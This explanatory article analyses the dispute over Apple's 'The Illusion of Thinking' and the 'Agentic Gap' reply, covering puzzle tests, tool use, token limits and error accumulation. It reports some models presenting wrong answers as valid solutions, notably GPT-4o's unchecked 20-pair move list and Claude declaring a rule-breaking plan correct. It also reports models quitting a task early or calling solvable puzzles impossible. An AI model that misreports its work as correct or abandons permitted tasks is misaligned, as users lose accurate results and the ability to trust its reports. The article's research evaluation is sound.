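# The "Agentic Gap" Reply to Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

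## What did Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" find?

The "agentic gap" is a name for the difference between what an AI language model can work out and what a text-only test lets it carry out. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) introduced the term in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, a reply to researchers at Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reported that leading "reasoning" models solve small logic puzzles well but fail almost every time past a certain size, and it suggested that the models may have met a fundamental barrier. Khan and his co-authors, who work at the drug company Pfizer and wrote in a personal capacity, replied that the models were failing at execution, not reasoning, because Apple's test gave them no tools. They described a model that solved a large puzzle once it could run code.

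The dispute matters because people cite the puzzles on both sides of a larger argument about whether language models are a direct route to artificial general intelligence. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took Apple's results as evidence that they are not, though he granted that many people also fail at the larger puzzles. If Khan and colleagues are right, the results mostly reflect the format of the test.

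### Reasoning models and the text-only condition

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A large reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. The tokens in that text are called thinking tokens, and Apple measures a model's effort by counting them. "Thinking" here is a label for the intermediate text, and part of the dispute is whether the label fits.

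Apple tested the models in a text-only condition, where each model had to write out every move of a solution and could not run a program. To solve a puzzle that takes 255 moves, a model therefore had to list at least 255 legal moves in the right order.

The researchers chose puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data. They note that people scored higher on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, but the models scored lower, as one would expect if the models had already seen some of the older questions. In a puzzle, an experimenter can raise the difficulty one step at a time while keeping the rules the same, and a program can check each move.

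### The puzzles

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the first peg, the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to bring the whole stack to the third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, it must come from the top of a peg, and it may never land on a smaller disk. Apple numbers the pegs 0, 1 and 2 and the disks from 1 (the smallest) upwards, and writes a move as the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. This is the three-disk solution that Apple's prompt gives as an example:

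```
moves = [
  [1, 0, 2],
  [2, 0, 1],
  [1, 2, 1],
  [3, 0, 2],
  [1, 1, 0],
  [2, 1, 2],
  [1, 0, 2]
]
```

The first three moves put the two smaller disks on the middle peg. The fourth moves the largest disk to its destination, and the last three move the smaller disks on top of it. The same method works for any number of disks. To move N disks, you move N − 1 out of the way, move the largest, then move the N − 1 back on top. If T(N) is the smallest number of moves, then T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1 with T(1) = 1, which gives 2^N − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Each added disk roughly doubles the length of the list of moves, though the rule gets no harder.

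River Crossing has N actors, each with an agent, and a boat that holds at most k people. Everyone has to get from the left bank to the right, and the boat cannot cross empty. On either bank or in the boat, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With two pairs and a two-person boat, five crossings are enough. Agent 2 takes actor 2 across and returns alone, both agents cross, agent 1 comes back, and agent 1 then brings actor 1 over. Apple set k to 2 for two or three pairs and to 3 for more. Three pairs need 11 crossings. In this puzzle, N is a poor predictor of the solution's length, and the hard part is finding a next crossing that breaks no rule on either bank.

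The other two puzzles matter less to the later argument. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers face each other across one empty square and must swap sides by sliding or jumping, never backwards. The swap takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges N blocks from two stacks into a single stack in a given order, moving one block at a time from the top of a stack.

### How Apple ran the tests

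Most of the experiments compared a reasoning model with a standard model built on the same base. Apple compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its standard model V3. Outsiders can read the intermediate text of these models but not of OpenAI's o3-mini, so Apple used o3-mini only where the analysis did not need that text. The researchers took 25 samples from each model for each puzzle instance and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

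A simulator for each puzzle then played through the answer move by move, checking that each move was legal and that the final position matched the goal. A solution did not have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. That is a severe standard for a list of several hundred moves. How much of the collapse resulted from this standard, or from the limit on output, later became a main point of dispute.

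### Three regimes and a collapse

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though this happened at somewhat larger sizes for the reasoning models.

Apple also compared the models using pass@k, which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds, and gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens. This was fairer to the standard models than a plain count of right answers, because they could use the tokens for extra attempts while the reasoning models used them for thinking. The three regimes appeared under this measure too.

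Accuracy dropped steeply on Tower of Hanoi as the number of disks grew. As Marcus reads Apple's graph, Claude with thinking solved just under 80% of the seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% at eight disks and collapsed at nine.

The number of thinking tokens rose with puzzle size at first, then began to fall close to the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly well below their token limits. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive and interpret it as a limit on how far this kind of model can use extra computation. The measurement is compatible with that interpretation, but we can't determine from token counts alone why a model stopped early.

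Apple also extracted every candidate solution from Claude's thinking text and ran it through the simulator. On easy puzzles, Claude tended to find a correct solution early, then went on to explore wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it found the correct solution late, after many wrong ones, and beyond the collapse point it found no correct solution.

Two transcripts in Apple's paper illustrate this. In the first, Claude finds the three-move answer to a two-disk Tower of Hanoi straight away, then goes over it six more times, partly because a line in the puzzle description appears garbled in the transcript. In the second, a River Crossing puzzle with only two pairs, Claude abandons legal opening moves because it wrongly detects violations. It settles on a plan whose third crossing brings agent 2 to the bank where actor 1 stands without an agent, and declares the plan correct. Here the model misapplied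 a rule stated in the prompt, on a puzzle that didn't involve a long list of moves.

### Uneven results across puzzles

Solution length did not explain the models' failures. Claude with thinking was nearly perfect on five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. On ten-disk Hanoi, its first error often came around move 100, while in River Crossing it produced valid moves only up to about the fourth.

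Shojaee and colleagues suspect that training data explains the difference. Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise with solutions all over the web, while River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are probably rare there. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture because Apple could not inspect the models' training data. The obvious alternative is that River Crossing offers more choices at each step. The researchers answer that at these small sizes, the search for an 11-move crossing is still far smaller than the search for a 255-move Hanoi solution. That answer is weakened by the fact that a model that can apply the recursive rule for Hanoi does not need to search.

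Performance was also uneven within a single puzzle. Models sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made a mistake before move 50 with twelve. A program applying one rule would not do that, and Apple takes it as a sign that the models apply what they have learned inconsistently across puzzle sizes.

### Handing the models the algorithm

Both sides build on an experiment that separates knowing how to solve a puzzle from carrying out the solution. Apple added pseudocode (a program written in near-English) for Tower of Hanoi to the ordinary prompt. The pseudocode defines a procedure that takes the number of disks and the source, target and spare pegs as inputs. If there is one disk, the procedure moves it to the target. Otherwise, it calls itself to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target, and calls itself again to move the others on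 top of it. In the prompt, Apple also reminded the model to keep track of which disk is on top of each peg and invited it to use the algorithm as a scratchpad.

Shojaee and colleagues expected these instructions to help, because devising a solution should take far more computation than following one. But the models, which Khan and colleagues identify as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, made this result central to the paper's case in a message to Marcus. He wrote that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent", and that he was not claiming people have no limits.

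Following the pseudocode by hand takes some work because the procedure calls itself. Whoever executes it has to remember where every disk is and which of up to N nested calls are unfinished. A computer stores this information automatically, but a model in the text-only condition has to write it down or track it implicitly for hundreds of moves.

Critics objected that the models already knew the Hanoi algorithm, so giving it to them added no new information. They may well be right, since Claude recites the recursive procedure while rechecking its answer in the two-disk transcript. But the objection does little to weaken the finding, because if the models knew the algorithm all along, their failures on large towers were failures of execution from the start. It does cast doubt on whether the result holds for less familiar puzzles.

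To address that doubt, Apple repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a puzzle that needs fewer moves and seems less familiar to the models, and that they fail at smaller sizes. Again, performance did not meaningfully improve and collapsed at a similar point, so Apple concludes that the weakness is general.

However, the two tests are too different to support that conclusion. The Hanoi pseudocode fixes every move in advance, while the Checker Jumping pseudocode is a backtracking search. It tries each checker one and two squares forward, continues from any legal position, and backs up at dead ends. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, and may have to write out many false starts. Failure could as easily come from the search as from sloppy execution, so the Hanoi test isolates execution better.

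Khan and colleagues call the Hanoi result the most revealing finding in Apple's paper, and they agree that it shows the problem is in execution. But while Shojaee and colleagues regard following a long series of logical steps as a basic part of reasoning, and a system that cannot do it as a poor reasoner, Khan and colleagues consider it transcription that any sensible problem-solver would hand to a computer.

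### From the measurements to a barrier

Apple's strongest claim is that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The experiments show only that a handful of models, writing out moves without tools, fail on four kinds of puzzle beyond certain sizes, and that giving them an explicit algorithm does not help on two of those puzzles. Inferring a fundamental barrier from these results requires assuming that writing out a flawless list of moves is a fair test of reasoning, and that what stopped these models would stop others of the same type. The paper acknowledges that its puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning tasks, and that Apple could not examine the internal workings of most of the models.

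The models date from around the beginning of 2025, and their developers have long since replaced them. Apple has also revised the paper. The version Shojaee and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, adds another pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, and an appendix that answers the main criticisms. There Apple drops Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs, some of which critics had shown to be impossible, and defends its decision to withhold tools.

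## What do Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan argue, and what does their experiment show?

Khan and colleagues posted their ten-page comment on 23 June 2025, in reply to the first version of Apple's paper. They accept Apple's measurements and praise the design of the puzzles, but they dispute that the measurements show a limit on reasoning. They support this with an argument about what the test allowed and a few experiments of their own on River Crossing.

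### The argument

Khan and colleagues start from Apple's finding that models given the Tower of Hanoi algorithm collapse at about the same puzzle size as models without it. They reason that a model that fails with the right procedure in its prompt does not lack knowledge of how to solve the puzzle, so the fault must lie in carrying the procedure out. Apple's test did not let the models do that by writing and running code. The argument also rests on an empirical premise, that the failure disappears when a model has this tool. Khan and colleagues conclude that the collapse reflects the limits of the interface rather than of the models' reasoning.

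Khan and colleagues come close to accepting Apple's opposing view that following a given procedure is part of reasoning. When they summarize Apple's results, they call verifying and executing a long series of steps "a more fundamental capability than high-level planning". If so, it is hard to see why failing at it would not reflect a weakness in a model's reasoning.

The first and last premises also rest on different puzzles. The evidence that models fail even when given the algorithm comes from Tower of Hanoi, while the evidence that tools remove the failure comes from River Crossing, with two OpenAI models that Apple did not test. The algorithm for Tower of Hanoi determines every move, so a program only takes over writing out the moves. In River Crossing the solver has to find the moves, and a program can do that too. Success there therefore does not show that the models lacked only the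 ability to execute a solution.

### The River Crossing tests

Khan and colleagues first gave River Crossing to o4-mini, a reasoning model, without tools. It found no valid solutions beyond trivial cases, and failed on the puzzle with five actor-agent pairs and a three-person boat (N = 5, k = 3). Sometimes it produced long, flawed chains of reasoning that concluded a solvable puzzle was "logically impossible". Khan and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people give up on a task after repeatedly failing to affect the outcome. More concretely, they argue that the model could not keep track of the position and search through all the options in text, and wrongly attributed its failure to the puzzle being impossible.

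They then gave a Python interpreter to o4-mini and to GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Both solved the puzzle for two pairs with a two-person boat, and for three, four and five pairs with a three-person boat. Apple's three-pair puzzle is harder because its boat holds only two people, and Khan and colleagues do not report a run with the interpreter on that version.

In most of these cases, the models wrote a breadth-first search. The program starts from the opening position and lists every safe position reachable in one crossing. From each of those, it lists the safe positions one crossing further on, discards any it has already seen, and repeats until everyone is on the right bank. Because it checks shorter routes before longer ones, the first solution it finds is a shortest one. The method needs no insight into the puzzle, because the computer does the searching once the model has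 coded the rules correctly.

The two models handled a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat differently. GPT-4o judged an exhaustive search infeasible and settled on a plausible but wrong pattern of crossings. It used Python to generate a complete list of moves from the pattern, which it presented as the solution. Khan and colleagues found the error only when they ran the list through their own simulator. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it wrote a simulation that exposed the fault. It then switched to what Khan and colleagues call a "paired-couples" algorithm, tested that by simulation too, and printed the moves.

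They derive two grades of agency from this contrast. First-order agency is using a tool to carry out a plan without checking whether the plan is sound, as GPT-4o did. Second-order agency is using a tool to test one's plan and replacing the plan when it fails, as o4-mini did. They liken the first to Daniel Kahneman's fast, intuitive "System 1" and the second to his slow, deliberate "System 2". They also consider a system limited to first-order agency a safety risk, because it may confidently carry out a harmful plan. The comparisons with Kahneman's systems describe the two transcripts vividly but add no evidence about how either model works. The distinction between the grades is useful, though, because a program that runs without error can still implement a bad plan.

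### Why five pairs are harder than twenty

Khan and colleagues call the 20-pair puzzle a high-complexity task, far beyond the point where models had collapsed. It takes more moves than the five-pair puzzle but is much easier, because the boat holds one more person.

The safety rule explains why. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with his or her own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. A three-person boat can carry just one complete pair. If a pair crosses in this situation, a pair must also bring the boat back, and nothing has been gained. To get past this point, the solver has to move actors and agents separately. Here is one way to do it with five pairs, in Apple's notation, where a1 is an actor and A1 is that actor's agent:

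```
 1  right   a1 a2 a3
 2  left    a3
 3  right   a3 a4
 4  left    a4
 5  right   A1 A2 A3
 6  left    a3 A3
 7  right   A3 A4 A5
 8  left    a1
 9  right   a1 a3 a4
10  left    a1
11  right   a1 a5
```

The sixth crossing is the awkward one. Three pairs have reached the right bank, and the boat can return safely only with all three agents, which undoes the fifth crossing, or with a complete pair. Returning a pair looks like a step backwards, but it allows the three agents then on the left to cross together.

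The same crossing shows why the puzzle cannot be solved with six pairs. At most two pairs can be on the right bank once a pair has taken the boat back, so four agents would be waiting on the left, but the boat holds only three. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, proves that the puzzle has no solution when N is 6 or more and k is 3 by listing every position that can be reached from the start and showing that the finishing position is not among them. A two-person boat is enough for up to three pairs, a three-person boat for up to five, and a four-person boat for any number.

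With four seats, the bottleneck disappears. Two pairs cross and one pair returns, so each round trip leaves one more pair on the right bank. After N − 2 round trips, two pairs remain on the left, and they cross together. The total is

2(N − 2) + 1 = 2N − 3

crossings, or 37 for 20 pairs. No one is ever at risk, because every actor travels and waits with his or her own agent. Adding a pair adds two crossings of exactly the same kind. This is the method o4-mini found, although The Decoder's *Researchers push back on Apple study*, a news report on the comment, describes its solution as taking 39 moves. One unnecessary round trip at the end would account for the difference, and it would not make the solution invalid.

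GPT-4o was also wrong to rule out an exhaustive search, and Khan and colleagues were wrong to agree, because the feasibility of a search depends on how the solver represents the puzzle. Efimova shows that a solver can count only the actors and agents on each bank, ignoring who is who, and put the names back in afterwards. With N pairs, this gives 6N + 2 safe positions, including the side the boat is on. That is 32 positions for five pairs and 122 for twenty, which a program can search almost instantly. A program that tracks each person by name has about 6.3 million safe positions for twenty pairs, and searching those might well be too slow in a chat tool.

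Khan and colleagues are also wrong to attribute the early collapse on River Crossing to the demands of a "PSPACE-complete" problem. Apple's version is not one, so its difficulty for a language model needs another explanation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Ito, Langerman and Yoshida (2012) proved that one generalization of river-crossing puzzles is NP-hard even when the boat holds only three, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. But Apple's puzzle has one fixed safety rule, N and k alone determine whether it has a solution, and a two-line procedure gives a solution when the boat holds four.

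### The same puzzle without tools

Khan and colleagues do not report a text-only run at N = 20, k = 4, so their experiment cannot show that tools made the difference there. The model that failed without tools did so on harder settings, and the reader has to assume that it would have failed on this one too.

Results from another model make that assumption doubtful. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave River Crossing to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using Apple's prompts with small changes. They tested only solvable settings, with 2 to 100 pairs and boats of two to four people, and ran each setting ten times. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat by writing out the moves, without using many more tokens than on small puzzles. The paired-couples method needs 197 moves for that puzzle. Gemini struggled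 most with the three-person boat. The four-pair and five-pair puzzles took the most tokens, and the five-pair puzzle had a notably poor success rate.

This shows that a reasoning model without tools can solve this setting at five times the size, though it does not prove that o4-mini would have managed 20 pairs in text, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a different model. The results also fit the puzzle's structure better than the number of moves. Gemini had little trouble with the two-person boat, even though three pairs then need 11 crossings, as many as in the five-pair solution above. Familiarity may also have helped, since three pairs in a two-person boat is the classic form of the puzzle, in print for centuries.

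### The impossible instances

In the first version of its paper, Apple kept the boat's capacity at three people as it raised the number of pairs past five, which made the puzzles unsolvable, and counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out the mistake thirteen days before Khan and colleagues published their comment, and they cite him for it. Scoring a model on unsolvable puzzles doesn't measure its ability, so Apple's results for six or more pairs are not evidence of collapse.

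Lawsen goes further and says that the models received zero for correctly recognizing that the puzzles had no solution, but he offers no transcripts in which they did so. In Khan and colleagues' own test, o4-mini also called solvable puzzles impossible. If a model says this about the solvable puzzle with five pairs, saying it about the unsolvable one with six is little evidence that it recognized the difference. A fair test would mix solvable and unsolvable puzzles and check whether the model can tell them apart.

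Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs from their revised paper. They did not replace them with puzzles for a four-person boat because, they say, the larger boat changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it less suitable for testing planning. The paired-couples method supports this claim. Shojaee and colleagues also say that the correction does not change their main finding, since most of the models already collapse at three pairs.

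Apple's argument is stronger here, because impossible puzzles at N = 6 cannot explain failures at N = 3. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute Apple's poor River Crossing results to the unsolvable settings, and say that models "effortlessly" solve large instances once the tests exclude those settings. But their large instances all use the four-person boat, and their own trials show that a strong model can still fail a solvable five-pair puzzle. Their results do cast doubt on how general the collapse at three pairs is, because Gemini 2.5 Pro handled that size easily.

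The broader pattern persists in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, among them River Crossing. Accuracy again dropped steeply once puzzles passed a certain size, which differed from puzzle to puzzle.

### How much the experiment can support

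The experimental record is three shared ChatGPT conversations: one with o4-mini without tools, one with GPT-4o with tools and one with o4-mini with tools. Khan and colleagues do not report any success rates or number of repeated trials. Apple took 25 samples for each puzzle and model, and Khan and colleagues criticize it for leaving out confidence intervals. By that standard their own comparison is anecdotal, but anyone can check the moves against the rules.

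This weakness matters most for the distinction between the two grades of agency. A single success and a single failure at 20 pairs cannot establish that o4-mini usually checks its plans or that GPT-4o usually doesn't. Even if the difference held up over many runs, its cause would be unclear. o4-mini was trained in long reasoning and GPT-4o was not, and they may also differ in how well they write code, how much computation they spend on an answer and how they decide when to call a tool. To separate self-correction from these other differences, an experimenter would have to run each model many times and count how often it started with a bad plan, how often it tested the plan and how often it then found a better one. It would also help to tell GPT-4o to simulate its answer before giving it. If it then succeeded, it would seem more likely that GPT-4o lacks the habit of checking its plans than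 the ability to do so.

The 20-pair test does show a model using a tool to correct itself. After its first plan failed, o4-mini found a method that works for any number of pairs. The test does not show that tools got the model past a reasoning cliff, because the puzzle with a four-person boat has no cliff at that size.

Guasch and Valdez (2025) nonetheless take up the distinction in *The STAR-XAI Protocol*, which makes second-order agency the central aim of a method for training AI agents through dialogue. In their case study, a model plays a board game under a detailed rulebook while a human supervisor approves its proposals or signals an error. They credit the model with second-order agency when it withdraws a plan the supervisor has approved and proposes a better one. Since the rulebook requires the model to check its plans, the study shows that a procedure can induce self-correction,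 but it does not test whether models fall into the two grades that Khan and colleagues describe.

Only the contrast at N = 5, k = 3 holds up. Khan and colleagues report that o4-mini failed this puzzle in text and solved it with Python, so the model and puzzle are the same in both conditions. The lack of repeated trials matters less here because Gemini's difficulties with the same puzzle make the text-only failure believable, and a correct breadth-first search will find the solution every time it runs.

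To write a working search, o4-mini had to represent the boat, the two banks and the safety rule correctly and choose a suitable method. So a misunderstanding of the puzzle probably doesn't explain its failure in text. To that extent, Khan and colleagues are right that a text-only score can miss something a model is able to do.

But the result does not fit their explanation that the model fails because it has to write out too many moves. The solution takes only 11 crossings, and a solver who doesn't distinguish between individuals has only 32 safe positions to consider. In text, o4-mini could not keep track of the position while trying alternatives, or find the one return trip that makes a solution possible. The interpreter did both. Khan and colleagues call this work execution, but for most people who try the puzzle, it is the part that takes thought.

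## Do output limits and accumulated errors explain the collapse?

Two possible explanations of the collapse don't involve tools. A model may reach its output limit before it finishes listing the moves, or it may make one mistake in a long list, which is enough to fail under Apple's scoring. Tower of Hanoi is the best of the four puzzles for testing both explanations because its solutions are long and require no search. If length alone can cause a collapse, it should cause one in this puzzle.

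### A joke rebuttal and its token formula

The best-known argument about output limits comes from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Alex Lawsen of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, listing the model as first author under the name "C. Opus". Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen as saying that he had intended "obvious satire" but realized he had "messed up" after a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about the same quality. The Decoder reports that he also found the paper's spread "kind of scary".

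Many readers took Lawsen's paper for a serious rebuttal, and Khan and colleagues cite it to support their own argument about token limits. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calls it an error-ridden joke and complains that people kept sharing it as if it were convincing. But Lawsen was right about the impossible River Crossing puzzles, so his claims about Hanoi need checking on their merits, even if the paper was a joke.

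In the first version, Lawsen assumes that Apple's format makes a model write out the whole sequence of moves again at every step. At 5 tokens per move, a puzzle with N disks then needs about

T(N) ≈ 5(2^N − 1)² + C

tokens, where C is a fixed overhead. Lawsen concludes that 64,000 tokens are enough for seven or eight disks, which is about where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 collapse.

The match is a coincidence that depends on two mistakes. The formula assumes that the model writes a new list after every move, but Apple's prompt asks for one complete list per candidate solution. The formula also puts the limit at six disks, not seven or eight, because seven disks would take 80,645 tokens. Claude solved most of its seven-disk puzzles within 64,000 tokens, which would be impossible if the formula were correct.

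In a revised version, Lawsen corrected the formula so that the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of moves, at about 10 tokens per move. By this formula, the models would reach the output limit at 12 or 13 disks. He concedes that the collapse comes earlier, and says instead that the models choose to stop.

Lawsen also asked four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5) to solve the puzzle with 15 disks by writing a function in the programming language Lua that would print all 32,767 moves. The models answered in under 5,000 tokens with "very high accuracy", though he says in a footnote that he could not afford enough trials for a statistically powerful sample. He describes these as the models Apple tested, but Apple tested only one of the four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

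More trials would not make the experiment much more informative. A recursive Hanoi program takes about ten lines, and changing it from three disks to 15 means changing one number. The test shows that the models can state the algorithm, perhaps from memory. Apple had already given the algorithm to the models it tested and seen no improvement, so the open question was why models fail to carry it out.

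### How much room a solution needs

Khan and colleagues make the same argument with better arithmetic. They estimate that a move such as "[1, 0, 2]," takes about 8 tokens. A 13-disk puzzle takes 8,191 moves, or 65,528 tokens, just over the limit of 64,000. They call a collapse at about this size "mathematically inevitable" and prefer the name "resource cliff" to "reasoning cliff".

Khan and colleagues are right about 13 disks but wrong that Apple's models failed at about that size. The models collapsed at around eight disks, where the complete list of 255 moves takes about 2,040 tokens, or 3% of the output limit. Marcus had already made this objection in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He granted that some large Hanoi puzzles need more output than a model can produce, and that Apple should have dealt with this, but pointed out that 255 moves fit easily.

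Khan and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that thinking tokens bring the real limit below 13 disks. They estimate that a model spends about 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on thinking for moderately complex puzzles. The 12-disk list takes 32,760 tokens, so even with 20,000 more for thinking, the total is under 53,000 and within the limit. Apple's prompt provides a better argument, because it tells the model to include the complete list whenever it explores a possible solution in its thinking. A model that drafts the 12-disk list once and then copies it out needs 65,520 tokens, which exceeds the limit. With eight disks, however, there is room for 31 copies of the list.

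The position of the first mistake is more informative than the totals. In reply to the token-limit argument, Shojaee and colleagues point to early errors on ten-disk puzzles, around move 100 of 1,023, and add that the first error with eight disks typically comes around move 40 or 50 of 255. Running out of tokens would cut off the end of the move list, so it cannot explain illegal moves this early.

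A long text could still cause errors before it reaches the output limit. Khan and colleagues point out that models lose track of information as the text they are working from grows, and they suggest that this causes illegal moves. One of Apple's results fits this idea. With eight or more disks, the standard models sometimes got further into the solution before their first error than the reasoning models did, and standard models don't generate thousands of tokens of thinking before they start listing moves. But Khan and colleagues describe this problem as inherent to the transformer, the architecture of every model Apple tested. If so, Apple's test detected a limitation of the models themselves.

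### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets m moves right in a row is

P(success) = p^m.

Khan and colleagues work this out for 13 disks, which take 8,191 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time has a chance of 0.9999^8191, or about 0.44, of producing a flawless list. They argue that Apple should have compared its results with a baseline of this kind, because a steep fall in accuracy may be what to expect from a good but imperfect model. Lawsen makes a similar calculation for individual tokens but rejects it as an account of what models can do, because it assumes that they never notice and adapt to their own limitations.

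The table shows the chance of a list with no errors for two values of p, and how many tokens a list takes at 8 tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance at p = 0.9999 | Chance at p = 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 248 | 99.7% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,016 | 99% | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 97% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 90% | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 66% | 0.03% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 44% | under 0.001% |

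In the last column, accuracy falls from 94% to almost zero with seven more disks, even though the model stays equally reliable on every move. A sudden drop can therefore happen without any change in how a model works, so it is weak evidence that the model has stopped reasoning.

But the accuracy of the models Apple tested fell faster than a constant p predicts. Claude solved just under 80% of the seven-disk puzzles, which corresponds to a p of about 0.998. At that p, it should have solved about 60% with eight disks, but it solved almost none. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if Claude's true success rate with seven disks was only 60%, a constant p predicts 36% with eight, and the probability of one success or fewer in 25 attempts would be roughly 1 in 5,000. Variation in p between attempts doesn't explain the drop either. It would make accuracy fall more slowly with length than a constant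 p does, because the attempts with a high p would still often succeed.

DeepSeek-R1 gives a similar result. If it solved 95% of the five-disk puzzles, a constant p predicts that it would solve about 65% with eight disks. It solved 18.2%. The 95% is an assumption based on Claude's near-perfect score with five disks. With about 25 samples, R1's true rate with eight disks could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 37%, still far below the prediction.

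Because the solution method is recursive, the first 127 moves of the eight-disk solution are the seven-disk solution with two of the pegs swapped. A model that can usually solve the seven-disk puzzle should therefore usually get through the first half of the eight-disk one. Yet its first error typically comes around move 40 or 50, so the model is more likely to get the same moves wrong when they are part of a larger puzzle.

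This rules out a constant error rate, at least for these models, but not one that rises with the size of the puzzle. A model might work less carefully on a longer list, or lose its place more easily among more disks. Both would be failures of execution, as Khan and colleagues maintain, but their formula assumes random errors at a constant rate.

### Removing the randomness

Shojaee and colleagues tested one source of errors, which is that a language model normally picks each token at random from a range of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how much the model strays from the most likely token. They ran their main experiments at a temperature of 1, then ran R1 at zero, where it always picks the most likely token. R1 still collapsed, and it failed at eight disks, one disk earlier than before.

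This shows that unlucky sampling did not cause the collapse. Errors could still have accumulated, because even without randomness a model makes a mistake whenever the token it rates most likely is wrong. Temperature also affects more than the number of errors. In Blocks World, R1 solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles at the normal temperature but collapsed on them at temperature zero. Evidently some randomness helps the model, perhaps by helping it leave unproductive lines of thought.

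The short puzzles are better evidence against accumulated errors. Shojaee and colleagues note that models also collapse on Checker Jumping with four checkers on each side, which takes 24 moves. For independent errors to reduce success to 5% over 24 moves, a model would have to get about one move in nine wrong. Claude solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time, so the ordinary rate of copying errors does not explain the collapse on Checker Jumping.

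### Asking for a few moves at a time

To remove answer length as a factor, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. Each new request started from the position the model had reached, until it solved the puzzle or made a mistake. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

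The "Agentic Gap" reply concludes that the original failures came partly from "cognition limitations" and not only from limits on output. The experiment supports the claim about output, since no single answer was long. It is weaker evidence about accumulated errors, because the model still had to get all 255 moves right and one bad batch ended the trial. Gemini was also not among the models in Apple's study. With only ten trials, the true success rate could be as high as about a quarter even if every trial failed.

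In a second experiment, two copies of the model took turns, each receiving its partner's latest moves and proposing the next few. This worked worse, and the pair began to struggle with only four disks. In most trials they made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. The four-disk puzzle can be solved in 15 moves, so output limits and accumulated errors can't explain this failure.

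### Did the models give up?

Lawsen fell back on the remaining explanation, that the models could have continued but chose not to. He cites a social-media user's replication in which a model stopped partway through a Hanoi solution, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Khan and colleagues apply the idea to Apple's finding that thinking tokens decline near the collapse. They argue that a person who had to plan thousands of moves mentally would "rationally disengage", and that the models may have learned a rudimentary form of the same behaviour. Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR, quoted in The Decoder, also sees the decline as evidence of good judgment.

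Some models clearly do stop early and say so, and a simulator that scores such an answer as a failure does not show whether the model could have finished. But this does not fit most of what Apple reports. A model that declines to write a long list leaves it unfinished or describes the method, rather than making an illegal move a fifth of the way through and presenting the result as a solution. Shojaee and colleagues also kept only answers that followed the requested format, including the moves, so they probably filtered out most open refusals. Counting the answers that stop short with every move legal would show how many failures came from stopping early.

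Giving up on eight disks is also hard to call rational, since the full list of moves fits easily within the output limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini's tokens per request fell on the larger puzzles even when they asked for only a few moves, so the prospect of a long answer cannot be the whole reason. They think the model implicitly recognizes that the puzzle is beyond it. That is possible, but token use would also fall if the model simply settled on a wrong answer sooner.

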